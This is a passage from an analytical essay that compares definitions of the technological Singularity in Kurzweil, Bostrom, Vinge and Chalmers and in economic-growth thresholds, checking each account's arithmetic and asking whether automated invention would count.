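In the early 2030s, then, people would build as much computing capacity each year as there is in all human brains. He says that this will not be the Singularity, because it does not yet amount to a profound expansion of our intelligence. By the mid-2040s he expects $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second, so the same spending would buy

10^9 × 10^26 = 10^35

This is a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and on that basis he sets the date at 2045.

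In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page reconstructing Kurzweil's calculation, the research group AI Impacts questions his choice of a billion. The figure might give an upper bound, a date by which something disruptive should have happened. But Kurzweil doesn't explain why the threshold should be a billion rather than a thousand or a million, and it is unclear why the events he predicts for the early 2030s would not already be a profound transformation.

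A second problem is that the calculation counts only hardware. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* points out, among other flaws, that the shrinking of transistors has slowed and that software does not advance along a smooth curve. One breakthrough can also speed up a whole field, as happened around 2012 with deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. Yudkowsky is blunter about software and says you can't time AI with Moore's law. These objections make the date more uncertain, and the Singularity might come well before 2045 as easily as after it.

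### What he has kept and what he has changed

Kurzweil has kept both dates. In a 2024 interview with Science Friday, a radio programme, he said that a machine would probably pass the Turing test before 2029, but that he was sticking with 2045 for the Singularity. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him saying much the same on the Moonshots podcast around the start of 2026. Elon Musk was then predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in every area, within the year. Kurzweil thought that people would not be convinced that soon, but might be in 2027 or 2028.

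The computing trend behind the later date has not gone as he expected. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 calculations per second takes 30 doublings. Fitting them between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s requires a doubling about every six months, so he needed the growth rate itself to rise. In *The Singularity is Nearer* he reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after inflation, which works out at one doubling every sixteen months. Had the annual doubling of 2005 continued, the gain would have been more than 200,000-fold. He also told Science Friday that the long-run trend is "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which means ordinary exponential growth, since double exponential growth would curve upwards on such a graph.

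At sixteen months each, 30 doublings take 40 years. If $1,000 did buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, it would not buy 10^26 until the early 2070s. In 2045 it would buy several hundred thousand times too little, and higher spending could make up only some of the difference. The 2045 date is still in use, but the calculation that produced it no longer supports it.

Kurzweil's description of what will happen in 2045 has also changed, more than the date has. In 2005 he described the Singularity as a period and measured it by the total machine intelligence created in a year, which he put at a billion times all human intelligence. In 2024 he calls it an "event" in which people merge with AI and expand their own intelligence millions of times. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, a summary of the Moonshots interview, gives the gain as a thousandfold. These numbers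 do not all measure the same thing, so they are not enough to show that the forecast has shrunk.

According to the same summary, Kurzweil no longer equates human-level AI, the earlier milestone, with passing the Turing test, which only requires a machine to match an ordinary person. The AI now has to be expert in thousands of fields and able to combine insights from them. This makes 2029 a much harder target. It also undermines his explanation for the delay, because such a machine is far closer to the hundred scientists and engineers who he thought could start the acceleration than to a shopper.

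Kurzweil has always placed self-improving machines before the Singularity. In his 2024 book, he writes that during the 2030s, self-improving AI and maturing nanotechnology will unite people with their machines more closely than ever before. On his timetable, AI would be designing better AI for five to fifteen years before the Singularity.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's best-known number concerns the pace of technology in general. As early as his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) claimed that the twenty-first century will see something like twenty thousand years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000, rather than a hundred.

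It follows from one assumption, that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Call the rate in 2000 one year of progress per calendar year. It reaches 2 by 2010, 4 by 2020 and 1,024 by 2100. If every decade counts at the rate it ends with, the century's total is

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

That method overestimates the total, because the rate is lower for most of each decade than at the end of it. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is (10 / ln 2) × (2^10 − 1), or about 14,800 years. Both methods give tens of thousands of years, roughly a thousand times the progress of the twentieth century, as Kurzweil says.

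Most of this progress would come very late. On the smooth version, only about 310 of the 14,800 years' worth, or 2 per cent, would come between 2000 and 2045. The rate of change in 2045 would be about 23 times that of 2000, which would be bewildering to live through, but the curve has no special feature at that point, and by 2100 progress would be 45 times faster again. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) sets the twenty-thousand-year claim beside the idea that, after the Singularity, our society will seem as remote as the Ice Age does to us. The arithmetic might support that for 2100, but for 2045 it suggests a distance more like the one between us and the early eighteenth century.

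There is also no agreed way to measure a year of progress. The figure is only as reliable as the evidence that the pace doubles every decade, and some of that evidence comes from lists of important events.

### The charts of milestones

Kurzweil plots events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. For each event, the graph shows how long ago it happened and how much time passed before the next one. The first complex cells appeared two billion years after the first life, while the Web appeared fourteen years after the personal computer. With both axes logarithmic, the points fall close to a straight line, which he takes as proof of continual acceleration.

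One objection is that Kurzweil chose the events himself. Someone who left out the personal computer and added more events from the age of the dinosaurs would get a different graph. Kurzweil answers by combining fifteen lists compiled by others, including lists from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The line becomes thicker because the lists disagree about dates and events, but the trend is the same. The physicist Theodore Modis then grouped the events into 28 clusters and found the same trend.

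This is a good answer to the accusation that Kurzweil rigged his own list, but it's weaker evidence about history. The lists are not fully independent, since two of the fifteen are by Modis himself. More seriously, the compilers were all looking back from about the same date. People know far more about the last century than about any century of the Stone Age, and they care more about it. A compiler who gave similar space to the last hundred years, the last thousand and the last ten thousand would produce a line much like Kurzweil's, whatever had happened.

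The shape of the line supports this suspicion. Life began roughly four billion years ago, and the gap before the next event is two billion years, about half that time. The personal computer was about thirty years old in 2005, and the gap before the next event is fourteen years, again about half. If every gap is half of the time left until the present, events become more frequent without limit as they approach the present. Their frequency follows the curve 1/(T − t), which reaches infinity at time T, and here T is 2005, the year the graph was drawn. Events did not become infinitely frequent in 2005, so at least part of the pattern must come from measuring time backwards from the present.

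Critics make a similar complaint about his charts of particular technologies, such as computer memory and internet hosts. The LessWrong post *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* accuses him of cherry-picking by leaving out the many technologies that have broken his law. Passenger aircraft, for instance, fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. Kurzweil could reply that his strongest claims are about information technology, and that everything important will eventually depend on it. But the second claim is a forecast that the charts can't establish.

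Technological change has still accelerated. Tools now change far more in a thousand years than they did fifty thousand years ago. But the charts are too weak to show that the pace doubles every ten years, let alone to set a date for the Singularity.

### Is the account vague?

Kurzweil describes the decades before the Singularity in more detail than almost any other forecaster, so the criticism that he is vague about this period is mostly wrong. He predicts human-level AI by 2029, followed by self-improving AI and brain connections to the cloud in the 2030s, and gives rough figures for the computing power available along the way. These predictions are specific enough for anyone to check, and some may turn out to be badly wrong.

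Kurzweil is much less clear about what would count as the Singularity itself. He has described it as a period of very rapid change, the point at which unenhanced people can no longer follow technical progress, a billionfold increase in intelligence, and the merger of people with AI. He expects all of these to happen together, so he has little need to choose among them, but his descriptions would conflict if only some of them happened. For example, if by 2045 machines had made progress impossible for unenhanced people to follow, but hardly anyone had connected their brain to a machine, the Singularity would have happened by the test in his questions and answers but not by the definition in his 2024 book.

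Even the beginning of the period is uncertain. In 2005, Kurzweil wrote that the Singularity would begin with the fifth epoch. In 2024, he wrote that we will enter that epoch when AI passes the Turing test, which he expects by 2029. Together, these statements imply that the Singularity will begin by 2029, sixteen years before 2045, the date he gives for it.

Kurzweil comes closest to a single threshold with the point at which people can no longer follow progress, but this is a poor threshold. No scientist today can follow more than a small part of science, and Molly already felt that she was falling behind in 2004. Unless he specifies which people must be unable to follow progress, and how much of it, two observers could disagree by decades about when the threshold was crossed.

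### The test case

On Kurzweil's account, the test case is not the Singularity. Technology in the test case changes no faster than before, intelligence has not multiplied, and people have not merged with machines. A former researcher could still understand the machines' work as well as she understood her colleagues'.

Kurzweil would probably also deny that machines could take over research and continue at the old pace for long. Electronic circuits are so much faster than neurons that machines with the skill of human researchers would soon outpace them, and the machines could share everything they learned. If the pace did stay the same, it would count against his whole theory. Under his law of accelerating returns, progress keeps speeding up, and he needs machines to sustain that acceleration once they take over research.

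Kurzweil's Singularity could also happen without AI inventing new technologies by itself. He imagines a thousand scientists whose brains are mostly nonbiological, which makes each of them a thousand times more intelligent than today's scientists and a thousand times faster. Every year would be like a millennium to them, and they would soon invent ways to become more intelligent still. He would call that the Singularity, but if these scientists are still human, as he maintains, people would still be doing the inventing.

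## Bostrom's account: an intelligence explosion that ends in superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) drops the term "Singularity" in the first chapter of *Superintelligence*. He complains that people have used it "confusedly in many disparate senses" and that it has picked up utopian associations. He keeps Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and focuses mainly on the superintelligence it might produce.

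Kurzweil extends historical curves to predict when technology will transform human life, while Bostrom asks what happens once a machine has reached the human level, and how quickly. Bostrom puts little weight on growth curves, and his argument doesn't require human-level AI to be close. Readers have still connected his book with the Singularity. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, treats it as a leading defence of the idea that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human.

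If the word "Singularity" applies to Bostrom's account at all, it could mean the intelligence explosion or the superintelligence it produces. Automated invention would have to be one of these or a stage on the way to them.

### Five paths

Bostrom considers five ways to reach superintelligence and thinks AI is the most likely to succeed first. This route might start with a "seed AI", a program that can improve its own design. At first, the program would rely on trial and error and on help from its programmers. Later it would understand its own workings well enough to devise new algorithms, and recursive self-improvement could begin.

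Whole brain emulation would copy a mind instead of designing one. Engineers would scan a brain in fine detail and run its computational structure on a computer. This needs much better versions of existing technology but no theoretical breakthrough, so Bostrom gives it some chance of arriving first.

The remaining paths start from existing people. Bostrom considers biological enhancement, mainly through genetic selection of embryos, clearly feasible but slow, and thinks it would lead at best to weak forms of superintelligence. Better networks and organizations would probably only help people solve problems faster. He thinks brain–computer interfaces, on which Kurzweil's merger depends, are unlikely to produce superintelligence.

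Who does the inventing depends on the path to superintelligence. Genetically enhanced scientists would still be human, so that path could reach superintelligence before invention is automated. Emulation is harder to classify. If a company ran a thousand copies of one engineer's brain, no biological human would be doing the research, but it would be odd to say that no people were involved. Only the AI path clearly passes through automated invention, or at least the automated invention of better AI.

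### Three forms

Bostrom also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. One is speed superintelligence, which can do everything a human mind can do, but faster by something like multiple orders of magnitude. A brain emulation running ten thousand times faster than a biological brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing system across many general fields. Bostrom's example is MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with our communication technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a genius of Newton's or Einstein's calibre, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once, and new technologies would appear very quickly.

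A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Its thinking would be as far above ours as ours is above that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

Only this last form needs thoughts that no human could have. If machines as good as human researchers took over invention, and their owners ran enough copies at high enough speed, they could meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence without thinking any better than humans do. That brings automated invention much closer to superintelligence than the phrase "superhuman minds" suggests. But a company that automated its research wouldn't reach superintelligence immediately. The more demanding definition of ASARA has 30 copies of each researcher thinking at 30 times human speed. That speedup is less than several orders of magnitude, and the definition covers only the staff of an AI company.

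However, superintelligence is not the same thing as AI that invents new technologies. Bostrom's MegaEarth counts as a superintelligence even though all its inventors are human.

### How long a takeoff might last

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In Bostrom's account, it begins when a machine matches an ordinary adult who has access to the information and technology available in a developed country in 2014. It ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellectual capacity of all humanity. The "civilization baseline", where one system equals that combined capacity, falls between these points.

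He sorts takeoffs by their length:

| Takeoff | Time scale | What people could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try different policies, train experts, negotiate treaties |
| Moderate | Months or years | Apply existing institutions and systems, with little time to build new ones |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Rely on whatever they had prepared beforehand |

How long takeoff lasts is a separate question from when it starts. Someone could think that human-level AI is a century away and still expect superintelligence within a week of its arrival. Bostrom gives no date for the start. He thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one, though he doesn't rule out a slow one. He admits that nothing on this scale has ever happened so quickly. The Agricultural Revolution took centuries to millennia, and the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries.

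### Effort divided by difficulty

His reasons are in the book's fourth chapter, which begins with a simple relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, so it is high when a great deal of good work produces only a small improvement. Recalcitrance can change as the work proceeds. In a jigsaw puzzle, for example, the corners and edges are easy, the middle is harder, and the last few pieces are easy again because few places are left.

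Bostrom models the growth of intelligence as dI/dt = O/R, where I is intelligence, O is optimization power and R is recalcitrance. The outcome depends on how O and R change as I rises.

Suppose first that a team of human engineers supplies a constant effort c, and that recalcitrance is also constant, at k. Then

dI/dt = c/k, so I = I₀ + (c/k)t

where I₀ is the starting level. Intelligence rises by the same amount every year, which is linear growth.

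Now let the system do all the work on itself, with an effort equal to its own intelligence, so that O = I. If recalcitrance stays at k,

dI/dt = I/k, so I = I₀e^(t/k)

This is exponential growth, so intelligence never becomes infinite.

Finally, suppose that the work also gets easier as the system improves, with R = 1/I. Then

dI/dt = I², so I = 1/(T − t)

This growth follows the same squared law as the population forecast, which reaches infinity at time T. It produces a mathematical singularity instead of exponential growth only because self-improvement and falling recalcitrance occur together.

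Bostrom works through the exponential case and a version of the last one in which people keep helping. Before the system contributes much, outside effort alone doubles its intelligence every 18 months. Eventually the system's own effort equals everyone else's, and the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I) × I. With intelligence at that moment set to 1, the solution gives these values:

| Months later | Intelligence |
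|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 7.5 | 2 |
| 12.2 | 4 |
| 14.9 | 8 |
| 17.7 | 100 |
| 18 | Infinite |

With outside effort alone, the system would have doubled just once in those 18 months. Bostrom offers the example only as an illustration and says the pattern would break down as the system approached the physical limits of computation, if not before.

Recalcitrance could also rise. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, considers a system whose own effort and recalcitrance both increase in step with its intelligence. The two increases cancel out in the long run, and growth is only linear. He says that Bostrom doesn't mention this possibility, which is unfair, since Bostrom describes how recalcitrance rises once people have made the easiest improvements. But his worked examples leave it out. Adding it gives six combinations:

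| Who supplies the effort | Recalcitrance rises with I | Recalcitrance is constant | Recalcitrance falls as I rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, at a constant rate | Slower and slower | Linear | Exponential |
| The system, in proportion to I | Linear | Exponential | Infinite in finite time |

Growth is faster in every column when the system does the work, but an intelligence explosion also depends on recalcitrance. If the work gets harder in proportion to the system's intelligence, a machine that designs all its own improvements follows the same kind of curve as one that human engineers improve at constant difficulty. Human engineers can also produce exponential growth if their work keeps getting easier.

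### Why he expects a fast or moderate takeoff

Bostrom argues that the effort put into improving the machine will rise during takeoff. A human-level machine would attract money and researchers, and would later do more and more of the work itself. This could make takeoff fast or moderate even if recalcitrance, the difficulty of making the machine more intelligent, rose slightly.

He also gives reasons why recalcitrance might be low just above the human level. The owners of a program that thinks as well as a person could buy more computers and run more copies. A machine that read with a ten-year-old's understanding, but at a computer's speed, could master the Library of Congress within weeks. And the gap between a dull human mind and a brilliant one looks enormous to us, but may be tiny on a scale that includes all possible minds.

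The argument about reading looks weaker now. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, one participant asks why a machine that could read that fast would not already have read most of the internet on its way to the human level. Roughly that happened when developers trained language models on vast amounts of text long before the models could do most of what a skilled adult does, which used up much of this advantage early. The participant makes a similar point about hardware, arguing that a project that can profit from more computers will usually have bought them already. In any case, these are one-off gains. They could boost takeoff, but the system would have to keep improving itself to sustain it.

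### Crossover and automated invention

Bostrom calls the point where this becomes the main source of progress the "crossover". Beyond it, the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. He divides the total effort into three parts, from the system, from the project that is building it and from the rest of the world, and places the crossover where

O(system) > O(project) + O(world)

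From then on, most of the effort that goes into improving the system grows as the system does. *Superintelligence 6* shows how far an ordinary company is from this. If Google makes its search engine 10 per cent better, and its employees spend 0.5 per cent of their working time on searches, they save 0.05 per cent of their time. The next improvement then arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. The feedback is negligible because almost everything Google's staff need for their work comes from elsewhere.

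Crossover is the part of Bostrom's account that most resembles automated invention, but it concerns only the system's own improvement, so an AI could pass it without inventing a drug or an engine. Bostrom lists "intelligence amplification" and "technology research" as separate abilities, and imagines a specialized AI that is superb at designing molecular machinery but lacks skills in other areas. He suspects such a narrow inventor might not be possible, because research draws on so many kinds of understanding.

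Crossover also requires only that the system do more than half the work. Suppose the system supplies 55 units of effort, its programmers 30 and the rest of the world 15. The system has passed the crossover, but people still do nearly half the work, and their contribution may be indispensable. If the system can't decide which experiments are worth running, for example, progress would stop when the people left. Such a system would have passed the crossover without reaching what Cotra calls adequacy, the point at which removing the people would no longer stop progress entirely. A system could also reach adequacy without passing the crossover, if it could keep improving slowly on its own but contributed very little while people were helping it.

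Bostrom makes this less likely by requiring the system to dominate "across all significant dimensions of improvement". A system that did most of the programming would not qualify if people still did nearly all the work on hardware. But a system could meet this requirement while human researchers still did some of each kind of work, and automated invention involves no human researchers.

Another difficulty is that the date of the crossover depends partly on what one counts as the system. If a hundred AI programs improve one another with no human help, nearly all the effort that improves any single program comes from outside it. None of them has therefore passed the crossover, even though people have left AI research altogether. In a note, Bostrom considers two AIs that improve each other and suggests treating them as parts of a larger system. This is a sensible rule, and applying it to all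 hundred programs puts the whole group past the crossover.

Crossover is also only a stage in Bostrom's diagram of takeoff, after the machine has reached the human baseline and before it equals the whole of civilization. In his later scenario of how an AI might seize power, the explosion begins when a seed AI becomes better at AI design than its programmers, and that phase ends in strong superintelligence. He also allows that an explosion might start from a system that is especially good at programming and AI research but worse than people at most things. In that case, AI would take over the design of AI before it reached general human-level intelligence.

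### Precise but undated

Bostrom defines his stages and puts them in order. He is much clearer than Kurzweil about what would count as reaching each stage, but much less informative about when it will happen.

The definitions are less sharp than they look in the diagram. Bostrom says in a note that the crossover may be gradual, with the system outperforming the outside researchers at more and more of the work. He also doesn't estimate how capable a system would have to be to reach the crossover. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* complains about this, noting that many projects attract more effort without ever rivaling the rest of the world as a source of what they need.

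Bostrom says little about the period just before takeoff, which follows from his view that AI may give no signs to watch for. For brain emulation, he says that successfully emulating an insect's brain would be a useful milestone, because people could then estimate the remaining distance to a human one. AI might have no such milestone. Researchers might appear to be getting nowhere until they found the last missing component, and then discover that they were almost finished.

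Bostrom describes the signs that would appear during takeoff fairly precisely, though without dates, so it is misleading to call his precursors vague. He thinks there may be no visible signs before takeoff.

### What is being measured?

A more serious weakness is that the equation treats intelligence as a quantity, even though Bostrom never says how to measure it. He acknowledges that the equation is "merely qualitative" until someone does. Benthall notes that Bostrom also provides no units for optimization power or recalcitrance.

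*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay, argues that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in two senses, which undermines his case for an explosion. When he says that a superintelligence would be better than people at designing AI, he means intelligence as the whole range of human mental abilities, including the ability to design AI. But in his differential equation, intelligence has to be a single number. A wide range of abilities may not reduce to one number that rises as a whole, and a machine that scores high on some general scale might still be bad at designing AI.

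The choice of scale can even change the shape of the curve. Suppose a machine scores 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in successive years, which is exponential growth. On another scale, which counts how many times it has doubled, the same machine scores 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its growth is linear. Unless there is a reason to prefer one scale, the difference between steady progress and an explosion may be only a difference in bookkeeping. (Growth that reaches infinity in finite time survives this particular change, because the number of doublings also becomes infinite by the same date.)

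Bostrom himself finds general scores of little use. If we learned that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, he says, we would have no idea what it could do. He prefers to list important tasks and ask whether a system excels at them. That works for judging how powerful an AI would be, but it provides no number to put in the equation.

The best reply is to measure only an AI's skill at improving itself, which Bostrom says in another note is what matters most in a seed AI. One could measure that skill by the number of human researchers needed to do the same work. A system that did the work of 200 researchers would score 200, and its own effort would equal its score by definition. Recalcitrance would then be the number of researcher-years needed to raise the score by one. A comment on *Superintelligence 6* similarly suggests that productivity might be easier to measure than intelligence. A comment on the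 2018 essay adds that self-improvement doesn't need a single quantity, since an AI could improve several abilities at once.

This reply preserves the equation, but only as a description of an explosion in the ability to do AI research, whereas superintelligence means outperforming people in virtually every domain. To get from one to the other, Bostrom needs a further claim, that a system good enough at improving intelligence could develop any ability it lacked, including social and political skill. That is plausible, but it is a claim about what AI research can achieve, and no growth curve can establish it. Later mathematical models require the same choice of measure. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, for example, starts from an unspecified measure of an AI's capability.

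### The test case

In the test case, machines do all the inventing, as fast and as well as people did. As a single system, they have passed the crossover, because they do all the work on their successors. They may also match the civilization baseline in research, since they have replaced all the world's human researchers without any loss of output.

They are not superintelligent, though, and there has been no explosion. In terms of the equation, optimization power is large and comes entirely from the machines, but their intelligence doesn't rise. That is possible only if recalcitrance is effectively infinite, so that no amount of effort makes a new generation better at inventing. AI has taken over invention, but takeoff has stalled partway. If the Singularity is either the explosion or the superintelligence at the end of it, the test case has not reached it.

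Bostrom would doubt that machine intelligence could stay stalled. Even if nobody could design a better machine, the owners could run more copies, which would raise the machines' collective intelligence. Invention would speed up unless somebody stopped the owners from doing this.

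## Definitions that ask for superhuman minds, unpredictability or explosive growth

The most direct objection to counting automated invention as the Singularity comes from Vinge (1993), who popularized the term. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he wrote that for him "superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he thought, people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". By his definition, no number of machine inventions would count as the Singularity unless a mind greater than a human one was involved.

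### Superhuman minds

Vinge compares the coming change to the rise of humans among the animals. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows. People can predict in their heads what an action would do, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could do this far faster than we can would be as different from us as we are from lower animals, and they might create still more intelligent minds in even less time.

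Vinge lists four ways such minds could arise. A computer might "wake up" with superhuman intelligence, or a large computer network might do so together with its users. People might become so closely connected to computers that one could reasonably call them superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. The last two need no independent AI, so Vinge's Singularity could happen while enhanced people still did all the inventing. In his talk *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) had dropped biology from his main list and added "Digital Gaia", a world full of tiny networked sensors and processors. He still expected the Singularity between 2005 and 2030.

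Vinge also distinguishes weak superhumanity from strong. Weak superhumanity is much like Bostrom's speed superintelligence, a humanlike mind that runs faster. He asks readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. A year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the captors, so the prisoner would probably find a way out after a few years of thinking. Strong superhumanity takes more than speed. Vinge doubts that a dog's mind would ever reach a human insight, even if it ran very fast through a thousand years of a dog's life.

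This distinction weakens his objection to automated invention. Machines that were only as good as human researchers but a thousand times faster might well produce the glut, but they would also be weakly superhuman. When Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the essay with Vinge on an email list, he accepted that sped-up copies of human minds would be a form of superhumanity as far as the outside world was concerned. A glut could come without superhumanity only if machines invented a great deal while thinking no faster or better than people, perhaps because there were so many of them. Machines that merely matched human researchers might therefore meet Vinge's definition of the Singularity once somebody ran them on much faster computers.

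Vinge also discusses automated design when he describes a future with no Singularity. In that future, computers become very powerful, but people can't automate the increasingly complex design work needed to improve them further. Hardware stops improving, and no superhuman intelligence ever emerges. Vinge says people would probably see this as a golden age, but that it would also be the end of progress. So he thinks the routes to the Singularity that depend on better hardware need automated design, but he doesn't think automated design is enough.

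### The symptoms Vinge expected

Vinge expected people to notice two changes before the Singularity. Automation would take over jobs at higher and higher levels, leaving the truly productive work to a shrinking elite, until the old predictions of mass technological unemployment came true. Ideas would also spread faster, and even radical ones would soon be commonplace. When he began writing, he could easily think of ideas that would take decades to enter the culture. By 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

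Research is among the highest-level jobs, so automated invention would be close to the last stage of the first symptom. It fits Vinge's account best as a late precursor. However, he gives no figure for either symptom, and the spread of ideas would be hard to measure, so these signs alone would show that the Singularity was getting closer but not how close it was.

The event itself might be no easier to recognize. Vinge expects it to surprise even the researchers responsible, who might have been adjusting a few settings on a program that had never done anything interesting. Intelligence tests would not help much, because a test on which humans can get the maximum score cannot measure how far a mind exceeds that level. Vinge already thought in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the maximum score on any written intelligence test.

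A superhuman mind could still reveal itself by solving problems that everyone else had failed to solve, but its abilities might be uneven. In 2010 Vinge described beings that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", which is a very strict standard. A machine centuries ahead of us in physics would not meet it if it were worse than us at humor.

### The point where forecasts fail

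For Vinge, superhuman minds would also bring unpredictability. He calls the Singularity a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". *What the Singularity Actually Means* (Magnus, 2026), a blog post that an AI wrote to a human blogger's outline, treats unpredictability as the whole definition. It argues that the Singularity describes people's inability to see what is coming, not a property of machines. On this view, AI as good as a human expert in every role would be like a billion more professionals, and we could still forecast that world because we know what professionals do. We could not do so once AI was better than any human at deciding what to do.

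That argument is too hasty in ruling out automated invention at the human level. Nobody can predict an invention in full detail without already having invented it, so a billion more inventors would make the next decade much harder to forecast than the last one, even if none was smarter than a person.

Some forecasting might also remain possible after superhuman minds appear. In the 1998 debate, Hal Finney considered the popular comparison that posthumans, the superhuman successors of people, would be to us as we are to insects. A butterfly understands nothing about human society, but it treats a human as a large animal that might be dangerous, and this simple model often keeps it alive. Lice and cockroaches have done very well alongside people. Finney concluded that we might likewise predict some simple things about posthumans. In the same debate, Vinge made a more modest claim than in his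 essay, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances.

The weaker claim is easier to believe, but it makes a poor threshold. Damien Sullivan, another participant, pointed out that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747. He suggested that companies are already a kind of superhuman intelligence, so in one sense the Singularity had already happened. The economist Robin Hanson, who had hoped to focus the debate on a definite theory, ended by complaining that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come when there were superhumans, without specifying how fast.

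Magnus concedes that people can identify a prediction horizon only after passing it. A failed forecast proves little, because some forecasts have always failed. A steady decline in the accuracy of, say, five-year forecasts would be better evidence, but people would have to wait five years to learn that the horizon had been near. Unpredictability is more useful for explaining why people might fear the Singularity than for determining when it has happened.

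### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers sets out a chain of steps, which makes it easier to see where automated invention belongs. By "AI" he means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is superintelligence. He argues:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
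4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention.

Chalmers gives two main reasons to believe the first premise. First, the brain is a machine, and people should eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster.

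The second premise depends on whether people build the first AI by an "extendible" method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction is not extendible, since getting better at it does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation may not be either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is not more intelligent than the original. Chalmers expects programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible, and he thinks emulated brains could help discover such a method.

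The third premise restates Good's argument more carefully. The first AI+, AI₁, is more intelligent than its designer, so it should be able to design AI₂, which is more intelligent than AI₁ by at least the same ratio, and so on. This assumes the proportionality thesis, that design ability grows at least in proportion to intelligence, but the thesis only has to hold until AI reaches superintelligence. If superintelligence means a hundredfold increase in intelligence, that takes 49 generations with gains of 10 per cent each (1.1^49 is about 107), or 12 with gains of 50 per cent.

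Chalmers regards diminishing returns, in which each gain is smaller than the last, as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He replies that small differences in ability can make large differences to what someone designs. His example is Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing important. The example is suggestive, but Turing also had an unusual education and gifted colleagues, and one comparison between humans can't show that the pattern continues for dozens of generations of machines.

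Automated invention could begin at different points in this sequence. An average human could not do advanced research, so AI in Chalmers's sense might not be able to either. AI that matched the best researchers could do it without being AI+. Human engineers might also extend their method to reach AI+ before handing over the design work. Chalmers allows that the process might start from a system well below the human level overall, if it could improve itself. Only the last step requires machine designers, and he uses "singularity" for the explosion that follows.

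Chalmers also shows that the argument can work without general intelligence, given some capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a link between that capacity and the ones people care about. If the link were weak, there might be an explosion in machines' ability to program and build AI without a comparable change in science, medicine or engineering. He suspects that the links will be strong enough, and thinks the most likely obstacle is that people or machines will choose not to continue.

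An AI that thinks like a person but a million times faster is weakly superhuman by Vinge's definition, but it is not AI+ by Chalmers's, because Chalmers does not count speed as intelligence.

### How fast an economy would have to grow

Thorstad divides any singularity hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, the claim that its growth will accelerate, and the claim that this acceleration will cause a discontinuity in human history. Chalmers and Bostrom choose intelligence, which is hard to measure. Governments already measure economic output, the quantity economists choose.

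The clearest numerical definition comes from the Yale economist William Nordhaus, who defines the Singularity in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) as the time when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), set a higher threshold for what they call "explosive growth", requiring world output in a single year to exceed 130 per cent of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing output with its previous peak excludes recoveries. If world output fell from 100 to 70 and then rose to 95, growth in the second year would be 36 per cent, but the economy would still be smaller than before the crash.

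In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum), Hanson defines a singularity as an overwhelming departure from earlier trends, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He thinks human-level machine intelligence might be enough to cause one, so unlike Vinge, he does not require superhuman minds. Econlib (2008) quotes his estimate that if the next transition followed the pattern of the last two, growth would speed up 60 to 250 times, and the world economy would double in a week to a month instead of about 15 years.

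The two parts of that estimate do not quite match. Fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 it is about three weeks. Doubling every month would need a 180-fold speed-up, and doubling every week would need a nearly 800-fold one. Hanson wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the magazine's opening was bolder than his last draft, which said only that such a break "may" come.

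Doubling times make the thresholds easier to compare. If output grows by a fraction g each year, it doubles in

ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years

At Nordhaus's growth rate of 20 per cent a year, output doubles in 3.8 years (0.693 / 0.182). At the 30 per cent used by Erdil and Besiroglu, it doubles in 2.6 years. For comparison, Jones's *AI and Our Economic Future* puts growth in the United States at about 2 per cent a year for the past 150 years.

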